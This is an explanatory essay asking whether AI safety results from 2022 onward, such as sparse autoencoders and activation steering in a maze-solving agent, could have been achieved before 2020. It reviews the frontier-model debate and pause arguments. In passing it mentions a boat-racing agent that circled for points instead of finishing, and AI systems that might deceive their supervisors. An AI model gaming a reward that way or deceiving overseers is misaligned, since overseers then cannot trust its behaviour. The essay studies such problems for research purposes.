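# AI safety experiments that could have been run before 2020

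## The claim that safety research has to wait for capability

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues a goal its makers never intended. Alignment is the part concerned with making systems pursue the intended goal. Some of the work is mathematics and argument, but much of it is experimental. Researchers train a system, or use one that someone else has trained, and observe or alter what it does.

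People in the field disagree about capability dependence, or how far a safety result depends on AI systems first reaching a certain level of ability. The leading AI companies hold that safety research needs frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given date. Critics think researchers could do much of it with theory and older models. The years before 2020 offer a way to check, because several well-known safety results from 2022 and later relied on methods and test systems that had existed for years. If researchers could have run those experiments much earlier, a lack of capability can't explain why they came late.

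### The companies' case

The fullest statement of this claim is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that a major reason it exists is the need to do safety research on frontier systems. It grants that smaller, weaker models could conceivably be enough for this research, but doesn't believe they are, because large models are qualitatively different from small ones and some of the differences appear suddenly as models grow.

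Anthropic then adds four more direct reasons. The most serious dangers might arise only in systems near human level, and progress on them may be impossible without such systems. Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Researchers also need to learn how methods and properties change as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work with large models could produce compelling evidence of the danger.

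Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Nobody can catch a model deceiving its supervisors if the model is too weak to deceive, and a cleverer experiment in 2016 would not have changed that. The point about methods is less clear-cut. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI tested the structure of debate on handwritten digits, with two programs revealing pixels one at a time to a weak image classifier that acted as judge. This was very different from an argument in English, but it was an experiment on debate. As for growth, a trend line needs data from small models as well as large ones, and somebody could have collected the small-model data early.

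Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a looser claim the same year in the company's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that safety and capability often have to advance together and that it is a false dichotomy to talk about them separately, though he also said that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should rise. He added, "Our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models." But a company that gives its safety staff its newest model will tend to do its best safety work on that model, whether or not an older one would have served. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* adds that the company does not expect to predict every problem from theory and prefers to learn by releasing systems step by step. That is a reason to run experiments, but it does not establish that they need the newest system.

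Capability might also matter to safety because strong models could do safety research themselves, a possibility that no old experiment can test. Altman's plan was to use AI to help people evaluate and monitor complex systems and, in the longer term, to help find better alignment techniques. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the researcher who formerly led alignment at OpenAI, Patel (2026) describes a similar hope that AI systems will themselves work out how to control superintelligence while AI progress is accelerating. If that works, capability will have mattered a great deal to safety, regardless of which experiments were run in 2017.

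### The critics, and an argument from history

Altman had shown a draft to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its theoretical work on alignment. In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, Soares (2023) agreed that safety and capability are often connected. But Soares argued that capability has traditionally run far ahead of safety, and that if capability progress stopped, there would be "many years' worth of alignment work" left to do. Soares's main example was interpretability, the effort to work out what a network computes internally, which people can pursue without advancing the frontier. A 2026 classification of 521 safety contributions found few that needed the strongest models of their day, which lends the argument some support.

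Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, drew the opposite lesson from the record. Before OpenAI launched its large language model GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing remotely like a general intelligence to study. By Belrose's account, they did theory, argued philosophy on the web forum LessWrong and occasionally ran toy experiments. MIRI has admitted that its efforts failed, and a research programme that the computer scientist Stuart Russell started in 2016 now looks mostly irrelevant to modern neural networks. Belrose calls this period the last "pause" and expects another to have similar results.

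The argument covers the relevant years, but it only describes what alignment researchers did before 2020 and does not show that better experiments were infeasible. Belrose's own essay gives a reason to doubt that they were. It notes that artificial neural networks differ from brains in that researchers have "full read-write access to their internals" and can analyse and change them at essentially no cost. This was as true of a small image classifier in 2015 as of GPT-4 in 2023.

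### What turns on it

The claim matters in practice because it affects whether a pause in AI development would help or hinder safety research. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Belrose objected that a pause would force researchers to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, which they could already align pretty well, and so deprive them of the feedback they learn from. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander reviews the debate and counts extra time for alignment as a real benefit of a pause, but says a short, immediate pause would use that time badly because technical work benefits from advanced models to experiment on. He contrasts it with a "surgical pause", which would wait until models had become more worth studying.

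Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes the point more sharply in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. In his account, models at the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and working on their alignment felt like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The comparison seems fair for research on deception but strange for research on mechanisms, because biologists worked out how genes switch on and off largely by studying bacteria, and much of that also applied to larger organisms.

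Amodei now wants to slow down because, he argues, current models have become a gold mine for research and even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Altman agreed in September 2026 that the industry needs to pace the frontier, in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Anthropic has since delayed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

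Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would go further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a unilateral pause in which the company moves its staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. The safety value of that plan depends on how much useful alignment work those people could do with the models they already have.

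If the older cases show that safety researchers left good experiments undone for years while suitable systems were free to download, there is probably a backlog today as well, and a pause would give people time to work through it. The same finding would also be awkward for advocates of a pause. Where experiments went undone for lack of attention, more time alone would not have helped, because the field already had years to run them and didn't.

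### A test for past results

For any safety result that arrived in 2022 or later, one can ask when each of these first existed:

1. a method, such as a training procedure or a way of analysing data;
2. a test system to try it on;
3. computing power that a university group could afford;
4. a way to measure the outcome, so that success and failure look different;
5. a question, written down somewhere, that the experiment would answer.

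An experiment's feasible date is the earliest year in which its method, test system, computing power and measurement all existed. If that year passed and nobody did the work, capability was not the obstacle. The test system can itself depend on capability, however, because it has to be good enough at something for the effect to show. If an agent moves through a maze at random, for example, researchers can't tell what goal it pursues. The test system should therefore be dated to the year when systems of the necessary quality arrived.

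Whether a question had already been published helps explain why an experiment was run later than it could have been. If the question was in print and nobody took it up, the field was short of people or interest. If nobody had asked it, the field lacked the idea, and capability may have mattered indirectly, since people sometimes think to ask about a behaviour only after a strong model has displayed it. In both cases the experiment was already feasible, and the delay came from a lack of attention.

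Delays also differ in what the field went without. Sometimes nobody tried the experiment, and the whole result was missing. Sometimes people in another field ran it for their own reasons, and nobody connected it with safety. An engineer who analyzes word vectors to improve a search engine has no reason to mention alignment, and alignment researchers may never see the paper. In that case only the connection was missing, and the later safety paper wasn't the first of its kind. In other cases researchers saw the effect but didn't measure it. In 2016 OpenAI described a boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race, but this example didn't show how strongly a system has to optimize a score before raising it stops serving the score's purpose.

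### Hindsight

The main risk in judging the past this way is that an experiment looks obvious once people know its result. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the general effect in 1975 by giving readers an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and telling some of them an ending. Those readers rated that ending as more likely, given the earlier events, than readers who were told no ending did, even when the ending was false.

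A researcher in 2016 had hundreds of possible experiments to choose from. The ones that would have failed never led to a famous paper, so nobody now asks why they weren't tried sooner. Small decisions found in later papers, such as which layer of a network to examine, look like details today but might have taken someone a year to work out. A toy result becomes more convincing once somebody reproduces it in a large model, but in 2016 nobody could know that it would carry over, and a sensible funder might well have chosen not to fund the work.

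The best protection against hindsight is dated evidence. A published proposal, or a nearly identical experiment in a neighbouring field, shows that people at the time could think of the idea and carry it out. Without either, it may still be true that someone could have run the experiment, but the claim that someone should have is much weaker.

### What researchers had to work with by the end of 2019

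A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps. In a typical layer, the network multiplies a list of input numbers *x* by a table of weights *W*, adds a list of constants *b*, and replaces any negative result with zero:

*h* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*)

*h* contains activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most improves performance. The weights stay fixed after training, but the network computes new activations for each input. Anyone who has the network on their own computer can record or overwrite the activations.

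A word embedding is a list of a few hundred numbers that represents a word. A program learns the list from the words that occur near that word. "Doctor" and "nurse" occur near similar words, so they get similar lists. Differences between lists can also carry meaning. If you subtract the list for "man" from the list for "king" and add the list for "woman", the nearest word other than those three is often "queen".

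In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, acts, and may receive a reward, which is a number. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The policy is the part of the agent that chooses actions. Here it is usually a neural network that takes in an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and outputs a probability for each possible move. The designer writes the reward, but training shapes only the policy, which may not end up pursuing the goal the designer intended.

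By the end of 2019 researchers outside the large companies could work with all of the following:

- word2vec (2013), Google's program for learning word embeddings, along with ready-made embeddings for three million words and phrases.
- Atari agents (2013 to 2015), which the London company DeepMind trained to play video games from the screen and the score, starting with seven games and reaching 49.
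- Image generators (from 2014), networks that turn a list of random numbers into a picture. By the end of 2018 the best of them produced convincing photographs of people who don't exist.
- CoinRun (2018), a simple platform game from OpenAI that generates new levels automatically, so that researchers can test an agent on levels it has never seen.
- GPT-2 (2019), OpenAI's language model, which continues a text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time. OpenAI released a small version in February and the full one, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

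Training GPT-2 or the best image generators from scratch took more computing power than most university groups had. Experimenting on them took far less, because their makers had released the weights and a single good graphics card could run them and record their activations.

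## Sparse dictionary learning on word embeddings

The individual numbers in a word embedding don't mean much on their own, and neither do most of the activations inside a neural network. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that activates on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It is hard to explain a network in terms of such neurons, so since 2022 many safety researchers have used sparse dictionary learning to look for better units. The method dates from the 1990s. By 2015 language researchers were using it to decompose word embeddings, and in 2017 a group at Carnegie Mellon University did so with a sparse autoencoder, the tool safety researchers took up five years later.

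### How the method works

The input is a large collection of vectors, which are lists of numbers of the same length. The aim is to find a dictionary, meaning a set of directions such that each vector in the collection is close to a weighted sum of only a few of them. For a vector *v*, a dictionary with *m* directions *d*₁ to *d*ₘ, and a weight *a* for each direction,

*v* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ

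where at most *k* of the weights differ from zero.

The dictionary usually has more directions than the vectors have numbers, so different mixtures can produce the same vector, and the limit *k* is mainly what narrows the choice. Suppose the vectors have two numbers and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) equals 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), but it also equals 5 × (0.6, 0.8) and infinitely many other mixtures. If *k* is 1, only 5 × (0.6, 0.8) is allowed.

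A good dictionary keeps the squared error small across the whole collection:

*E* = Σ ‖*v* − (*a*₁*d*₁ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ)‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and the sum runs over every *v*. At the start both the weights and the directions are unknown, so the program guesses the directions and then alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the directions fixed and fit the weights. For each vector, pick the direction that matches it best, subtract that part, match what remains, and stop after *k* picks.
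2. Keep each vector's choice of directions fixed and adjust the directions so that the error falls.

After enough rounds the error stops falling. The resulting dictionary may still be mediocre, and another random start can produce a different one.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced this approach in vision research in 1996. They applied it to small patches of nature photographs and obtained short edges at particular positions and angles, similar to the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. They used a penalty on large weights, which pushes most weights towards zero, instead of a strict limit *k*. In 2006 Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published K-SVD, a version for signal processing that updates one direction at a time. It takes the vectors that use a direction, subtracts the other directions' contributions, and replaces the direction with the one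 that best fits the remainder.

A sparse autoencoder replaces the search for weights with a small neural network. One layer computes all the weights at once, and a second layer adds up the directions:

*a* = max(0, *Mv* + *b*)

*v̂* = *a*₁*d*₁ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ

Training adjusts *M*, *b* and the directions to minimize ‖*v* − *v̂*‖² + λ(*a*₁ + … + *a*ₘ), where λ sets the penalty for using a direction. The weights may be less accurate than those from a full search, but the network computes them in a single step, which matters when there are billions of vectors.

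### Taking word embeddings apart, 2012 to 2019

In 2012 Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell built sparse word vectors directly from a table of how often words occur together. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues started from existing embeddings instead. They turned vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000 numbers, more than 90% of which were zero, then checked whether people could interpret the new dimensions.

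Faruqui and colleagues tested the interpretability of their sparse embeddings with the word intrusion test, which other researchers had devised in 2009. A judge sees four words that score high on one dimension and one that scores low, and has to pick the odd one out. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", for example, the intruder is "identity". Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Three judges averaged 57% on the original embeddings and 71% on the sparse ones. The sparse embeddings also did 4.2 points better on average in practical tasks such as sorting news articles.

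Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, had a more specific question. A word such as "tie" has several senses but only one embedding, and they wanted to know what had become of the senses. They argued that the embedding is close to a weighted sum of the embeddings each sense would have had by itself:

*v*(tie) ≈ α₁*v*(tie, sense 1) + α₂*v*(tie, sense 2) + …

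Under their model of how text is generated, each α is the share of the word's occurrences that carry that sense. To test this, they picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single invented word throughout the text, and trained new embeddings. With ten pairs, the cosine between an invented word's embedding and the predicted direction was about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still about 0.75.

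Knowing that the senses are in there doesn't tell anyone how to get them out, since one vector can be split up in infinitely many ways. The other words solve the problem. "Jacket" and "shoe" also need a clothing direction, so a dictionary that has to serve tens of thousands of words will tend to include one, and "tie" can use it too. Arora and colleagues ran a K-SVD program on 300-number embeddings trained on Wikipedia. They settled on about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms, and at most five atoms per word. For "tie" they got these five:

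| Words nearest to the atom | Apparent sense |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat, skirt | the item of clothing |
| season, teams, winning, league | sports competitions |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser, scoreless | a drawn match |
| wires, cables, wiring, electrical | possibly fastening things together |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo, contralto | none |

The clothing and drawn-match senses of "tie" are clear. Two atoms cover sport, the act of tying a knot appears at best indirectly, and the atom about singers is unrelated to the word. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the last atom or two are often mistakes. They also found about 100 atoms that seemed meaningless.

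"Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy" also compared the method with people, in a test it called a police lineup. The test used 200 words with several senses each, and described every sense by eight related words. The program or a graduate student was given one of the words and 20 senses, some belonging to that word and the rest to other words, and had to pick out the word's own senses. When the program chose four senses per word, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the real senses. It did about as well as students who were not native speakers but had used English for seven to ten years. The program scored the candidates using the word's full embedding as well as its atoms, so the result can't be attributed to the atoms alone.

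In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units on the embeddings of 15,000 common words. They collected 5,400 answers to word intrusion questions from judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The judges found the intruder 68% of the time for one set of embeddings and 75% for another, compared with 23% and 26% for the original dimensions, hardly better than guessing. Judges had done much better on the original dimensions in 2015, probably in part because Faruqui's group tested the dimensions that varied most, while Subramanian and colleagues chose theirs at random.

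In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (2019), Zhang, Chen and colleagues, including Olshausen, named the directions they found in word embeddings. They split "apple" into directions for technology, fruit, dessert and organism. They could also edit a word by adding a direction to its vector. Adding four times the "female" direction to "king" gave a vector whose nearest word was "queen", and adding four times the "vehicle" direction to "hospital" gave "ambulance". They couldn't interpret slightly under 10% of the directions.

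### How the method reached safety research

In November 2017, the same month that SPINE appeared, Chris Olah and two colleagues at Google published an article on what the neurons in an image classifier respond to. One neuron responded to both animal faces and car bodies, a clear example of the problem that safety researchers would later use sparse dictionary learning to address. The article and the SPINE paper had different readers. Olah later became a senior author of *Towards Monosemanticity*.

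Language researchers were also the first to apply the method to transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and nearly all later language models. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021), again with Olshausen as a co-author, studied BERT, a 12-layer model Google released in 2018. A transformer gives the same word different activations in different sentences, so the researchers could trace how meaning develops across layers. One direction responded to every sense of the word "left" in the input layer, but by the fourth layer only to the one in "he left the house". A simple classifier that used only the strength of this response to decide whether "left" was a verb did as well as a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. Another direction was unrelated to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)" in the sixth layer, but in the tenth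 they made up 95.5% of its strongest examples. The paper presented this work as a way to visualize language models and did not mention safety.

The safety motive for dictionary learning came in 2022, when Anthropic published a toy model of superposition, in which a network layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. If real networks do this, one neuron will take part in many unrelated features, and dictionary learning is an obvious way to separate them. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried it with sparse autoencoders and posted interim results on the AI Alignment Forum later that year. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's group with concentrating on this approach while Anthropic was still exploring it alongside others.

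*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), built on Sharkey's work. Their stated motive was that AI systems might one day deceive people, and that understanding how these systems compute their outputs could reduce the risk. They used two small public models with 70 million and 410 million weights. To score a feature, they had GPT-4 describe it from examples and then predict from the description where else it would be active. Their features scored higher than neurons and several other kinds of direction, but the lead shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last one.

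Anthropic's paper followed in October 2023. The team trained a one-layer network with 512 neurons on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They collected 8 billion sets of its activations and used them to train autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features, though they mostly studied one with 4,096. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't guess what it stood for. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

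SPINE's earlier human test was larger and used outsiders, but Jermyn's was stricter in another way, because it covered weak activations as well as strong ones. A neuron can seem to have a single meaning when judges see only its strongest examples, and those are the only ones the word intrusion test shows them.

### Whether the network could have been trained by 2018

Everything this experiment needed existed by 2018, except a reason to run it. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017. Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes explained sparse autoencoders, and Google had trained word2vec on about 100 billion words of news by 2013. The Pile, the text collection Anthropic used, came later, but GloVe embeddings had already been trained on a public archive of web pages that was large enough.

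Computing power wasn't an obstacle either. If the network had the usual proportions for its size, with internal vectors of 128 numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, training it would take roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. A GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card from 2017, could do that in about two weeks at a third of its top speed. One pass through the data for the 4,096-feature autoencoder would take less than another day. Yun and colleagues used a single 1080 Ti for their work on BERT, and learning the dictionary took about two days. Their experiment was therefore feasible as soon as BERT came out in late 2018.

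People could have done the scoring, as they had for SPINE. GPT-4 made it possible to score thousands of features cheaply, so the 2023 evaluations depended on model capability for their scale but not for their basic finding.

It is harder to say whether a group in 2018 would have made the right choices. Training such a small network on so much text would have looked wasteful to anyone who wanted a good language model. Anthropic did it because it suspected that long training produces cleaner features. Its team of two dozen had first tried standard dictionary learning, which overfitted, and had tried to train networks without superposition. They had to revive features that stopped responding during training, and they never found a single metric for whether the method was working. But Yun's group got recognizable features with the older algorithm and about 40 million vectors, half a percent of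 what Anthropic used, so a patient graduate student could have built a rough version.

Subramanian and colleagues ended their 2017 paper by saying that they were investigating sparsity in the hidden layers of more sophisticated networks. They seem to have meant training those layers to be sparse, rather than decomposing the layers of an ordinary network after training. Anthropic later tried sparse training and abandoned it because even neurons that were rarely active still responded to unrelated things. So researchers were already considering the general idea in 2017, but the plan as written might well have failed.

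### What static embeddings leave out

One good objection to the claim that language researchers had already done this work is that an embedding is only an entry in a lookup table. "Tie" has the same 300 numbers in a sentence about football as in one about weddings, and the table does no computation on them. Decomposing the entry shows what the program learned about the word from its training text, but not how a network uses that information to reach an answer. Safety researchers want to understand that use. If a model ever deceives its supervisors, they will need to know which internal features led to the deceptive answer, and an atom near "trousers" and "blouse" does not show that.

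The 2023 papers did contain evidence of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues gave a model unfinished sentences in which Alice and Bob visit a shop and Alice hands a snack to someone, so the next word should be "Bob". They also ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", copied some feature weights from that run into the original one, and measured how far the prediction moved towards "Vanessa". They needed fewer changes with their features than with directions from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script that no single neuron matched. Setting it to zero made the network worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding features at a high value made the network produce text that fitted those features' descriptions.

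The embedding papers did only part of the experiment. They showed that a sparse dictionary can recover meaningful directions from learned vectors, and that there can be several times more of these directions than dimensions. Arora's group wrote that the senses of a word lie in "linear superposition". The remaining steps were to apply the method to a network's activations and to run interventions. BERT's activations were available from 2018, and those of image classifiers earlier. Zhang's group was adding directions to word vectors in 2019, and in 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues altered the activations of language models to find out which parts caused a prediction.

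The delay was uneven. The work on embeddings came within two or three years of word2vec. The step to transformers came a little over two years after it was feasible, and the interventions on dictionary features took nearly five. These later steps were held up by the lack of a connection between language research and safety, not by the lack of a stronger model. That connection was public by 2023, when Bricken and colleagues credited Faruqui, Arora, SPINE, Zhang and Yun and noted that the decomposition was not new.

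### The setbacks of 2025 and the method's place in 2026

How much the delay mattered depends on how good the method is, and opinions of it have fallen since 2023. After *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic, OpenAI and others trained far larger autoencoders on far larger models. In 2025 several groups tested whether the features were useful in practice. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple classifiers trained on raw activations detected harmful requests better than classifiers that used autoencoder features, and the team gave the method a lower priority. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues found that much of the apparent advantage of autoencoder features in classification came from comparing them with weak baselines. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the advantage shrank once the researchers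 gave the ordinary classifiers a better way to combine information from across a text.

Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and in several settings the features got about the same average interpretability scores as those from trained networks. Anthropic had run a similar control in 2023 and found the result reassuring. Many features of its randomized network responded to a single token, and the team could make little sense of the rest. The two results are compatible because a feature that responds only to the word "file" is easy to describe, so it can score well on an automatic test while revealing nothing about how the network works.

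Changing a model's behaviour has been no easier. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies, report a comparison of two ways to make a language model answer in a chosen language. Directions taken from the average difference between raw activations scored 84.5, while the same technique with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two versions acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap. A successful edit also doesn't prove that an explanation is correct. In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit can change a model's answer by switching on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

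The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues recommends that researchers who already know what to look for start with an ordinary classifier on the raw activations, and that those who want to control a model's output try simple directions before training a dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues see a stronger case for autoencoders in open-ended exploration, where researchers don't know in advance what a model represents and can use the same features for many questions. Anthropic's example from 2023 still supports this. Its network had separate features for different kinds of base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. One of them responded to strings that contained hidden readable text, which nobody would have trained a classifier to find.

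Starting earlier would probably have revealed some of these problems sooner, because the work on embeddings already showed signs of them. Zhang's group found that several directions often shared one meaning and had to sort them into groups. Bricken's team found the same thing on a larger scale. Their dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, their dictionary of 4,096 had three, and still larger dictionaries had many more. This makes it doubtful that a network has one true list of features. Arora's group noticed that when they allowed more atoms per word, many of the extra atoms were noise. Subramanian and colleagues found that with 2,000 or more hidden units, the dimensions became easier to interpret but much less useful in practical tasks.

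Faruqui's group and the SPINE group also tested whether their sparse vectors beat the original ones at ordinary tasks, a practice that would have helped later safety research. The results were mixed. SPINE's vectors beat one set of embeddings on six of seven tasks, but beat the other on only three. The 2023 safety papers focused mainly on whether readers could make sense of the features, and the comparison with simple methods on raw activations became prominent only in 2025, after companies had spent heavily on scaling up. Heap's control requires only a network with shuffled weights, and human judges could have scored its features in 2019.

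A handful of studies on BERT or GPT-2 could have established, for the price of a few graphics cards, that a feature can be easy to describe and still perform worse than a simple classifier. Researchers would then have had a reason to make that comparison before they trained dictionaries with millions of features. Tests on harmful requests would have needed a more capable model that understood them, and poor results on BERT would have left open whether larger networks had cleaner internal representations. Few people in 2019 would have been free to follow up the work.

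## Activation steering in a small maze-solving agent

Sparse dictionary learning produces thousands of directions, and researchers then have to work out which to use. Activation steering starts from the behaviour they want to change and finds a single direction by subtraction, without training. In early 2023 a small team used it to make a maze-solving agent ignore a piece of cheese, and by May they had used it to make GPT-2 talk about weddings. Other researchers had been doing the same arithmetic on words since 2013 and on pictures of faces since 2015.

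### How steering works

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour. The simplest way to get one and use it has three steps:

1. Run the network on two inputs, *A* and *B*, that differ in one respect, and record the activations at one layer each time.
2. Subtract the activations for *B* from those for *A*.
3. In later runs on other inputs, add a multiple of the difference at the same layer and let the network finish its computation.

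If *h* stands for the activations that the network would normally have at that layer, the altered ones are

*h*′ = *h* + α(*h*(*A*) − *h*(*B*))

where α sets the strength. A negative α subtracts the vector instead of adding it.

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the blog post that announced the maze results in March 2023, explains this with an imaginary layer of two activations. Suppose they are (1, 3) when the maze contains cheese and (0, 2) when the same maze has none. The "cheese vector" is the difference, (1, 1). If the agent later reaches a square where the activations would be (0, 0), subtracting the vector makes them (−1, −1), and the remaining layers compute a move from those numbers.

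The subtraction cancels what the two inputs share, such as the walls, and leaves what the network computed about the cheese. Researchers hope the same numbers also represent cheese in other situations. Nobody designs networks to work this way, and training never exposes the later layers to activations altered like this, so the altered network could easily have produced nonsense.

### Words, faces and a sentiment neuron

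The same calculation on word embeddings leads from "king" to "queen", but the program only uses the result to look up the nearest word and doesn't feed it to a network.

In late 2015 Anders Larsen and colleagues applied the idea to photographs of faces. One part of their system compressed a photograph into a list of numbers, and another turned the list back into a picture. They averaged the lists for faces with some feature, such as glasses, subtracted the average for faces without it, and added the difference to the list for a new face. In 2016 Tom White used the method to make people in pictures smile. Both added the difference to the input of the picture-making network, which was built to accept any list of that kind.

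Other image researchers worked with a network's internal activations. In 2016 Paul Upchurch and colleagues used averaged activations from an image classifier to find differences that represented age or facial hair. They added these differences to an image's activations, then searched for a picture that would produce the new activations. In 2018 David Bau and colleagues added or removed trees and doors by switching groups of units in an image generator on or off, and found that they could add a door to a building but not to the sky.

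Language researchers had made about as much progress. In 2017 OpenAI trained a network to predict the text of Amazon reviews and found one unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. Holding that unit at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints. In December 2019, a month after OpenAI released the full GPT-2, Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues published Plug and Play Language Models, a method for changing the topic and mood of GPT-2's writing by adjusting its activations. It used a separate classifier or a list of topic words to set the target, and computed a new adjustment for each word it generated. The 2023 method computes one vector in advance and needs no classifier.

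Steering a policy differs from all of these because each move changes the next input. A vector recorded at the start of a maze has to keep working many moves later, in positions that neither of the original runs reached. The outcome also has a different interpretation, since an agent that takes another route may be pursuing another goal, whereas a changed picture has a new property.

### The maze study

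*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of 15 agents that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had already trained. The agent has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, the type of layer common in image classifiers. It receives the maze as a 64-by-64-pixel image and at each step moves in one of four directions or stays put. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so the agent learned to head for the corner as well as for cheese. In new mazes the cheese can be anywhere, so the two goals often conflict.

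The team collected about 5,200 mazes with a fork where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model that used only three distances correctly predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time. One of the three was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which shouldn't matter to an agent that has to walk around walls. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when this distance was short.

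About halfway through, the network computes 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. Each grid is a channel, and a position in it corresponds roughly to a place in the maze. The researchers moved the cheese around, looked at the grids, and found 11 channels whose positive values followed it. To check this, they replaced the activations in those channels with ones from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both, the move changed in 11%. This suggests that the channels carry mainly, but not only, the cheese's location. The difference was smaller in a broader check averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, and Mini and colleagues acknowledge that they would have expected a larger one if their explanation were entirely correct.

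The researchers then tried to redirect the agent by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at the position corresponding to where they wanted it to go. The agent often went there and ignored real cheese elsewhere in the maze.

To measure this, the team took the shortest path from the start to a target square and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities that the agent gave to the correct moves along it:

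*P* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*)

The root keeps long paths from scoring worse just for being long. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares with the cheese removed, *P* averaged 0.647 over all target squares when they edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels with a smaller value of +1.0 in each. Because these are probabilities per step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time at 0.647 and about 2.6% at 0.695, although it can often recover from a mistake.

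Many places remained hard to steer the agent to. The edit worked best near the route from the bottom-left start to the top-right corner and got worse farther from it. In some mazes it had almost no effect. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the team hadn't found.

The team had found the cheese vector earlier in the project, without searching through channels. They ran the network at the starting square with and without cheese, took the difference in activations, and subtracted it from the activations at every step. Across 100 mazes, this substantially lowered the probability that the agent took the path to the cheese at the fork. Using random numbers of similar size made the agent incoherent instead, so the vector's effect was not just damage to the network. The vector also worked in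 other mazes if their cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector did not make the agent seek cheese more.

Peli Grietzer, one of the team, suggested as an explanation that subtracting the vector might signal to the rest of the network that there is no cheese at that spot. Adding it would then be redundant, because the network has already detected the cheese. In many mazes the altered agent behaved exactly as if the cheese weren't there, though in a few it didn't. If subtracting the vector hides the cheese, the researchers changed what the agent perceives and may not have changed its goals.

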